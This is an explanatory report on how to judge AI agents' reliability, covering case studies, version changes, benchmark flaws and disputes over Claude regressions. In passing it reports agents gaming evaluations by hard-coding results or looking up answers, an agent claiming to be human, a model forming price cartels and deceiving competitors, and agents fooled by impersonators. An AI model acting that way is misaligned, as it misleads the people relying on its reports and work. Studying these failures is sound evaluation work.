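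A case study's outcome is a good guide to another workflow only if the two workflows share whatever produced it. If an agent succeeded at one firm because of its extensive tests, that success is a poor guide to a firm with hardly any, even if both write banking software in the same language. A hospital and a games studio that both have thorough software tests may be more alike in the respect that matters. When nobody knows what produced the outcome, the reader has to rely on overall resemblance, including the model, the scaffold, the type of task and the people supervising it.

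Kapoor and colleagues also mention that an agent with internet access may succeed by finding the answer to that particular problem online, and that this is hard to tell apart from success through skill at that kind of work. A reader whose own problem has no published answer should check the logs for such a lookup before expecting the same result.

Similarity matters so much that a short trial of one's own can be more useful than someone else's enormous log. Suppose a team uses another team's failure rate to predict its own. If the two workflows are no more alike than any two chosen at random, the average squared error of the prediction is at least 2ρσ², because each workflow differs from the overall average in its own way. If the team instead runs m sessions of its own, the average squared error is (1 − ρ)σ²/m. The two are equal when:

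m = (1 − ρ) / (2ρ)

When ρ is 0.2, m is two, so an unrelated team's failure rate is as poor a basis for an estimate as two sessions of one's own, however many sessions lie behind it. The other team's log is more informative when ρ is lower. It is worth about ten sessions of one's own at 0.05 and about 50 at 0.01. The log is also more informative when the two workflows are similar. If the squared difference between their failure rates is a tenth of what it would be for a random pair, the log is worth 20 sessions of one's own even with ρ at 0.2.

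These figures concern ordinary failures that a short trial can detect. A 20-session trial would almost certainly miss a fault that destroys data in one of every 1,000 sessions. A log of 6,852 sessions with the same fault rate would contain about seven examples, each with a record of what the agent did beforehand. A team can therefore study the other team's log to learn what might go wrong and run its own trial to estimate how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes.

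## Version changes and the limits of reproduction

A team that tries an agent in its own workflow doesn't have to generalise from someone else's, but its results describe the system as it was during the trial. Version churn (changes over time to the model, its settings or the product around it) can make those results outdated without the team noticing.

### What can change during or after a study

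An agent's behaviour depends on several layers, which different people control.

| Layer | Example of a change | Does a dated model name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains a new version | Yes |
| Serving hardware and software | The provider moves requests to another type of chip | No |
| Default settings | The product spends less time reasoning before it answers | No, though users can often choose the settings themselves |
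| System prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) | The product's maker adds a request for shorter answers | No |
| Scaffold | A coding tool updates itself and summarises long sessions differently | No |
| The outside world | A website redesigns its login page | No |

A dated model name identifies one set of weights, called a snapshot. For example, gpt-4-0613 is the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI dated 13 June 2023. The undated name "gpt-4" was an alias that OpenAI could point to newer weights. Even a fixed snapshot can behave differently when other parts of the system change. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the weights were the same.

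Developers also retire old snapshots. As of 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and that November it committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But outside researchers can't repeat a study on stored weights unless the company lets them run the model. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so researchers can run the same model again years later.

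### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests to a language model often get different answers even at temperature zero, a setting that should prevent this by making the model always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to changes in how busy the server is.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

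The results vary because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The same additions in the same order always produce the same rounding error, but dividing them up differently changes the order. When traffic rises or falls, the last digits of the results change too, and users can't see or control this. Thinking Machines repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results, which is evidence against the once-common explanation that the variation comes from the chip's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

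Such tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers made the order of the additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

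An agent's runs can diverge further, because one different word in a search query may lead the agent to different sources and then to a different plan. Long agent runs use millions of tokens. If two runs had a 1-in-1,000 chance of diverging at each token, the chance that they still matched would be 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and under 1 percent after 5,000.

With the fix, a researcher could replay a run exactly, provided the hardware, software and everything the agent read also stayed the same. But 20 exact replays would produce the same result 20 times, so they would give no more evidence about the failure rate than one run.

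### Three ways to reproduce a study

Researchers can reproduce a case study in three ways, each of which checks different claims.

| Method | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyse the released logs | Whether the published account matches what the agent did | How another run would turn out |
| Repeat the run on the same version | How much of the result was luck | Whether later models do the same |
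| Repeat the study on a newer version | Whether the finding still holds | Whether the original account was right |

Reanalysis can change a result without anyone running the model again. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's published score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 53.1 to 53.0 percent after an improved detector found three more instances of cheating. The change was small because the score is an average over many questions. In a study of one run, a single discovery in the logs could overturn the conclusion, for example if they show that a person fixed a bug the write-up says the agent fixed.

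Repeating a run on the same version is expensive, and a few repeats don't show much. Another attempt at Carlini's compiler would cost about $20,000. If it succeeded, two successes in two attempts would rule out only success rates below 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The outside world may also have changed, sometimes because of the original study. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents can find a growing number of solutions and hints on the web. Anyone repeating the vinext project with web access would have to keep the agent from copying vinext itself. Kapoor and colleagues also expect future agents to come across descriptions of their evaluations while working.

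Results from a newer model can show that a finding no longer holds, as Opus 4.6's did with Carlini's compiler, but they cannot show whether the original account was right. If the newer model does worse, the researcher still has to find out whether it has lost an ability or just behaves differently, which was the issue in a well-known dispute about GPT-4.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In July 2023, when many users were complaining that GPT-4 had deteriorated, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They had asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and many readers took this as proof that the complaints were right.

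The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. When they tried composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version still answered "prime" almost every time, while the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could distinguish primes from composites and that only the default answer had changed.

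Chen and colleagues later revised their test so that half the numbers were composite. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. If the June version still got only about 2 percent of the primes right, it must have been right about nearly all the composites, which fits a default answer of "composite". If the March version still got about 98 percent of the primes right, it must also have recognised about 70 percent of the composites, whereas always answering "prime" would have got all of them wrong.

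The revised test therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the default answer, but suggests that the March version had some ability that the June version didn't show. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The choice of composites may explain why the two teams got different results for March, since some composites, such as even numbers, are easy to rule out.

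Chen and colleagues also reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 to 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test treated as part of the program. The test also didn't check whether the code was correct.

Changed behaviour can still do harm. A company whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly as code would have had real failures in June, even if the model wrote code as well as before. The company could rightly say that its system had become less reliable, but not that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

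A researcher can distinguish changed behaviour from lost capability by adapting the setup to the new version, for example by removing the formatting marks. If performance recovers, the new version still has the capability. If it doesn't recover after serious effort, a loss of capability is more likely, though another prompt might still work.

In a single-workflow study, it is especially easy to confuse a worse model with one that needs different prompts or scaffolding, because the team has usually adapted both to the old version. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality* (2026), a host said that some users thought Claude 4.7 was worse than 4.6, while others said it only needed different prompts.

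### One shop, several models

Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, is one of the few workflows documented across several versions of a model. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, dealt with customers through Slack.

Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer.

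A follow-up, also called Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December. By then Anthropic had switched the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but it had also given Claudius software for tracking customers, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost. Anthropic also prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which the company considers one of the most effective changes. Customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, too. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

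A newer model was probably not enough to make the vending machines profitable. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the agents running its seven vending machines at technology companies had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. One of them, running Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

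Some failures changed form instead of disappearing. Anthropic added a second agent to act as Claudius's chief executive, and discounts then fell by about 80 percent. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Counting only discounts would have overstated the improvement.

Claudius also remained gullible. It accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that a staff member had been elected to the job. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract for future onion deliveries, although a 1958 US law prohibits such contracts. In The Wall Street Journal's test, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and lost its money, according to Futurism.

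In the Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders said that with the latest Sonnet model Claudius was better at not quoting prices that were too low. They also described a recent mix-up in which Claudius finished a purchase before reading the chief executive's message telling it not to. One founder recalled that the first shop had used Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's account from the time says Sonnet 3.7, so even the people who ran a study can misremember which version they used.

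*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick another Andon agent. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests it was less gullible than Claudius. But it had a different job, and the article doesn't name the model. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, the agent lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Andon had already split Claudius into parallel branches because one agent handled simultaneous requests badly.

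| Failure | First phase, 2025 | Second phase, 2025 | Accounts from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling at a loss | Frequent | Much rarer by December | Better at avoiding prices that are too low |
| Giving in to customers | Discounts and free goods | Fewer discounts, more refunds and credits | A different agent rejected a forged letter |
| Losing track of the facts | Invented a payment account | Accepted an unsupported vote count | A different agent recorded purchases it had not made |
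| Claiming to be a person | One episode | None reported | None reported |

The episode in which Claudius claimed to be a person is hard to interpret. If such episodes happened once a month on average, three months without one would have only about a 5 percent chance. But one episode in one month is also consistent with a rate of one every three years, and at that rate several months without an episode would be unsurprising. The underlying problem may also have taken another form. In the second phase, the two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer prompts. Both problems may have come from models drifting off task during long runs, though nobody has established a common cause.

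Newer models can also fail in new ways. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that in Andon's simulated markets, Claude Opus 4.6 formed price cartels and deceived its competitors. Someone who checked only for excessive generosity would have missed this. Performance can decline between versions too. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, Andon's simulation of the business, partly because it was vulnerable to hostile agents.

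Andon has since opened a full-sized San Francisco store with two human employees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 manages it with a budget of $100,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Early coverage included Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The store is more a new workflow than a repeat of the old one because it involves managing staff and a three-year lease, so its results can't show whether a newer model would run the original shop better.

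### Findings that expire and findings that last

Measured failure rates go out of date quickly because a change in any layer can affect them. A team that runs five sessions every working day needs 12 weeks to complete the 299 clean runs that would show a failure rate below 1 percent. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a team that always switched to the newest model might never finish. Staying on a fixed snapshot solves this, but the team then has to use an older model, and the measured rate may no longer apply after an upgrade.

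Checking whether an update has fixed a common failure takes less time than checking for a rare one. If a failure used to occur in one run in five and the update didn't reduce that rate, the chance of 14 clean runs in a row would be less than 5 percent. The chance of five clean runs would be about a third.

Claims that an agent can't yet do something also go out of date quickly. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. A year later, Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune that he doubted people could do much better than the AI. Petersson has an interest in saying so because his company builds AI-run businesses, but the December results also showed a large improvement. A better scaffold can make such a claim outdated even without a new model. Anthropic predicted after the first phase that better prompts and tools would fix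 many of Claudius's mistakes, and its later experience broadly supports this.

A documented success remains evidence that a model could do the task, whatever later models do. Opus 4.6, for example, built a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. But the newest model may not do the same when asked, because developers can change a model's default behaviour or restrict what it does, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

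An account of how a failure happened can also remain useful after the model changes. Andon Labs describes an incident in which customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only people's names, so it couldn't tell the impostor from the employee, and the sale fell through only because a person had to approve purchases. Giving the agent unique account details would close that gap whichever model was running. But a new model might still trust anyone who claims to be in charge, and a team can test for this in minutes with a forged message. A pass applies only to the version tested, so the team would need to repeat the test after each update.

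## Where benchmarks do better and where they share the problem

A team following one workflow can rarely tell whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one or they just had bad luck. Benchmarks are better for this comparison because researchers can give every version the same tasks and score them the same way. But benchmarks raise the same questions as case studies about how people chose the tasks, graded them and reported the results.

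### What standardisation buys

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Carlini's compiler, which gave a single result, cost half as much as all these runs combined.

A benchmark also has a denominator. Researchers fix the list of tasks before the first run, so readers who learn that an agent solved 200 of 500 tasks also know that it failed 300. Every model faces the same tasks, so one can't outscore another by getting easier ones, but it can by running in a better scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that four or more of the models on their list had been tested in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks.

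The statistician David Donoho credits shared benchmarks with much of machine learning's progress over 50 years, and Kapoor and colleagues cite his name for them, the field's "secret sauce". In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), Donoho describes the arrangement as a public dataset, competitors with the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on data they haven't seen. Researchers who have never met can try different methods, and everyone can see which worked. This explains how a field improves at whatever it has agreed to measure. Whether a higher score means more reliable work depends on what the benchmark contains.

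### Which tasks become benchmarks

A benchmark task needs a precise description and an automatic way to grade the result, and much ordinary work has neither. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can easily train a model on any task that has both, because reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) needs the same two things. For example, researchers use the Harbor platform to run benchmarks, but it is also a training platform. Even if a developer keeps the test tasks out of training, the model may have practised on very similar ones. Its score may therefore rise faster than its ability to do work that nobody can grade automatically.

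Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others passed incomplete fixes.

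The engineers in the audit judged 34 percent of the tasks broken, which leaves 66 percent sound. A model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 percent of the benchmark. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9 percent, so leniency probably doesn't explain all of these passes. On some tasks the model may have guessed the unstated requirement or been trained on the original fix.

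Benchmark tasks can also come from few sources. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. If a fifth of the variation in results lies between projects, and the issues are spread evenly among them, then by the clustering formula they provide about as much evidence about software projects in general as 55 independent tasks would, compared with at most five for a single workflow.

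### Selective reporting

A fixed list of tasks stops developers from hiding failed tasks, but they can still hide whole evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish a score for only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them tune models to its users' tastes.

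Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, even if all the versions tested are equally good. The highest of 27 such scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error were 10 points, the winning version would look about 20 points better than it was.

The site's operators replied that private testing was open to every developer, that it helps developers find the version people like best, and that a model keeps collecting fresh votes after its release. This answers part of the criticism, because releasing a version that people do prefer isn't a distortion, and fresh votes correct a lucky start. If the early votes stay in the average, an equal number of new ones cuts the 20 points to 10. But a developer with the resources to test more versions still gets more chances at a good one, and readers who don't know how many versions were tested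 can't tell how much to discount an early score.

Other benchmarks give developers similar freedom to choose settings. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that making a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy or left it unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons. A developer therefore can't be sure beforehand which setting will score best, and has a reason to try several and publish the highest result.

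### Whether a score measures what it should

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

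At least 27 percent of the reviewed benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means choosing tasks because they were easy to get. This can bias scores in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, when an exam bans calculators, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on that exam is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. The review stops at papers from 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not apply to the agent benchmarks of 2026.

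SWE-bench Verified seems less exposed to this criticism because its tasks are issues from real projects. But its grader only runs tests, while a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks other code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them which were which.

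The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the 47 human fixes, even though all of them had originally been accepted, so METR treated 68 percent as a perfect score. On that scale, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models scored 24 points lower on average than they did with the automatic grader. Some of the rejected fixes were just untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

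The adjustment depends on a small sample of 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's fixes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent, but with that uncertainty it could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

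In an earlier METR study (2025) that used harder issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of them, but none of the fixes that METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. *UTBoost* (2025) reports grading errors in SWE-bench Verified, which had counted 79 wrong fixes as correct because the program that read the test output missed many of the results.

### Errors in the answer key

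Mistakes in a benchmark can also cause an agent's correct actions to be scored as failures. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was late. The airline's policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

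Rabanser and colleagues, citing this audit, count errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they tested their 15 models on the other 26. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists other faults, including answer keys with the wrong passenger's details and requests that no agent could carry out because the dates had passed. Cuadron and colleagues also found that the instructions for 31 of the 50 customers were too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the key would accept only one.

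These problems capped airline scores at roughly 70 percent. Correcting them changed the models' scores by very different amounts.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original order may have been partly luck, since a six-point gap on 50 tasks is only three tasks, but GPT-5's gain of more than 30 points is too large to dismiss as luck. Someone who used the original scores to choose an agent for customer service could easily have picked the wrong one.

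The errors also distorted measures of reliability. When the answer key marked a correct solution wrong, an agent that was rightly confident in it looked overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence matched their results better on the 26 clean tasks than on all 50, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

τ-bench isn't unusual. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 of them, and BIRD's developers had left 47 of those unchanged in an update the previous November.

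### What the logs revealed

Most of these audits compared tasks with their answer keys. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues also examined what agents did to earn their scores, using a language model to search the logs and checking a sample of the flagged cases by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of research questions that require web browsing, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results straight into their code to pass the tests. The search may have missed other cases.

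The logs also showed agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that records only success or failure gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details, though a business would consider the leak more serious.

The official τ-bench code included an agent scaffold whose instructions contained worked examples, some of which were real benchmark tasks. The problem was not apparent from the scores alone, and Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues noticed it only after they had paid for the runs. They dropped that agent's results.

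### When scores are too low

Agents also fail benchmark tasks for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. A website may block the agent with a CAPTCHA, a file may be missing, or the browser may crash. On the three benchmarks that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues checked for such obstacles, agents encountered at least one in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. Agents sometimes succeeded despite the obstacles, so the obstacles didn't necessarily cause all of those failures. Instructions can also cause failures. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct answers because it wasn't sure it had found enough evidence.

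Kapoor and colleagues note that people can step in during an open-world evaluation, but that doing so across hundreds of benchmark tasks is impractical, as is giving each task a large budget. If each task in a 500-task benchmark had the budget of Carlini's compiler, scoring one model would cost $10 million.

Time limits also affect benchmark scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. More than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in a simpler one called Terminus-2, but the gap closed when the agents had up to 32 times as long. The score under the standard time limit had mostly measured how fast each scaffold worked. Speed matters to a user with a deadline, but it is weak evidence of which tasks the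 model can do.

Version changes affect benchmarks too. People and language models reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0 extensively before its release, yet within months Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. The repairs moved individual agents' scores by up to 12 points and their positions by up to three places, but the overall order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. A ranking can therefore be more stable than the scores behind it. The models can also change. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues report that some providers replace a model's weights without notice but keep its name.

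### How small a decline a benchmark can detect

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and an update lowers this to 77 percent. To detect the fall, testers first decide how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80 percent chance (called the power of the test) of noticing a real decline. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is about:

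n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With 0.80 and 0.77, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177), or about 2.64. Dividing by 0.03², or 0.0009, gives about 2,900 tasks per version. Because the difference is squared, halving the decline that testers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

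Few benchmarks are that large. The table shows the smallest drop from 80 percent that each sample size would detect with the same power.

| Tasks per version | Benchmark of that size | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | τ-bench airline | 25 points |
| 89 | Terminal-Bench | 19 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 7.5 points |
| 2,900 | None of these | 3 points |

With 500 tasks per version, testers would detect the three-point fall only about one time in five. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, running each version on 2,900 tasks would cost about $11,000.

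Testers can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are hard for any version and others are easy, and with separate samples one version may draw more of the hard ones. Pairing removes this source of noise. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, carry no information about which is better, so what matters is the share of tasks whose result changes. If that share is D, the number of tasks needed is about:

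n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Pass becomes fail | Fail becomes pass | D | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 440 |
| 5.7% | 2.7% | 8.4% | 730 |
| 9% | 6% | 15% | 1,300 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% | 33.8% | 2,900 |

Every row describes the same fall from 80 to 77 percent. In the last row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. The second row is a realistic guess for a consistent agent. In CRM-Agent-Bench, two rounds with the same model gave different results on 5.4 percent of tasks, and adding a three-point decline brings D to 8.4 percent. An erratic agent changes its results more often, so testing it takes more tasks, or several runs of each task to average out chance variation.

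Even a large paired test can miss what users care about, because an average doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose an update harms only very long sessions, which make up 5 percent of use, and cuts their success rate from 80 to 20 percent. The overall rate falls by three points, as it would if every kind of session had become slightly worse. Users with long sessions would find the product nearly useless, though most users would notice nothing. If the benchmark contains only short tasks, its score won't fall at all, so a developer's evaluations can miss a fault that users notice.

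Testers who already suspect long sessions need only about a dozen of them per version to detect a fall that steep. Testers without a suspicion have to check many kinds of session. If they check 20 unrelated kinds at the 5 percent level, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. They can learn which kind to test first from one detailed report by an affected user.

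The table sets the two methods side by side, taking each as people usually carry it out.

| | Single-workflow case study | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Real work that people judge closely, but in one setting and often with several possible causes | Many tasks under controlled conditions, but mostly ones that a program can grade, sometimes wrongly |
| Selection | People tend to publish striking outcomes, and the number of attempts is often unknown | The task list is fixed in advance, but developers can choose which versions, settings and scores to publish |
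| Comparing models | Weak, because runs are few and the work changes | Strong if the tasks, scaffold and budget are the same |
| Rare failures | Can show in detail how one happened, but seldom how often it happens | Usually too few runs to see one, and an average can hide it |
| Version churn | Hard to repeat the same work after an update | Easy to rerun, but tasks break and models may train on similar ones |
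| Cost | Almost nothing for a complaint, about $20,000 for Carlini's compiler | Under $2 per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but small changes take hundreds or thousands of runs |

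## Documented disagreements between user reports and systematic measurement

Users sometimes insist that a model has got worse while its developer's tests show nothing unusual. Several of these disputes from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough for outsiders to judge who was right. Users can be right that something changed and still be wrong about how much it changed or why.

### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

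In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent, and many suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. In September, the company announced that it had found three faults in the systems that run its models. The details below come from Anthropic's postmortem, its incident record *Model output quality* (2025), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

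| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September, mostly from 29 August |
| Server misconfiguration | Claude sometimes chose very improbable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The step that finds the most probable next tokens sometimes went wrong | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

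The routing error peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic estimated in its postmortem that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go there too, so one person could get repeated bad answers while another using the same model that week got none, and both could describe their experience accurately.

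Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Anthropic attributed this partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. If an agent makes a syntax error, sees a test fail and corrects the code, it still gets full marks on an outcome-only benchmark, even though the user saw the mistake and waited longer for the result.

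The average effect may also have been too small to detect. If misrouting cut a request's chance of success from 80 to 70 percent, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 1.6 percentage points even in the worst hour. By the earlier sensitivity calculation, testers would need about 10,000 separate tasks per version to detect that drop reliably.

Reading the affected conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to them, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. The three faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

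On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Those complaints also had a basis, since the final account lists Opus 4.1 among the affected models.

Users were therefore right that quality had fallen. The size of the fall is unknown because Anthropic published how many requests the routing error affected but not how much worse the answers were. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the faults is specific and includes code illustrating one of them, which is good evidence that the faults were real, but outsiders can't check whether anything else also lowered quality.

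### 6,852 sessions with Claude Code

In March and April 2026, complaints about Claude Code spread across X, GitHub and Reddit. Many users believed Anthropic had deliberately weakened it to control costs or free up computing power for newer models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, made the most detailed complaint. She posted it on GitHub around the start of April, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) shared the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". The logs behind the complaint may therefore be benvanik's rather than Laurenzo's, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint was about, produced the analysis.

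The analysis covers 6,852 session files, dated 30 January to 1 April, from four programming projects. The files contain 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. Claude counted how often the agent read files before changing them and how often the user had to interrupt it.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
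| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

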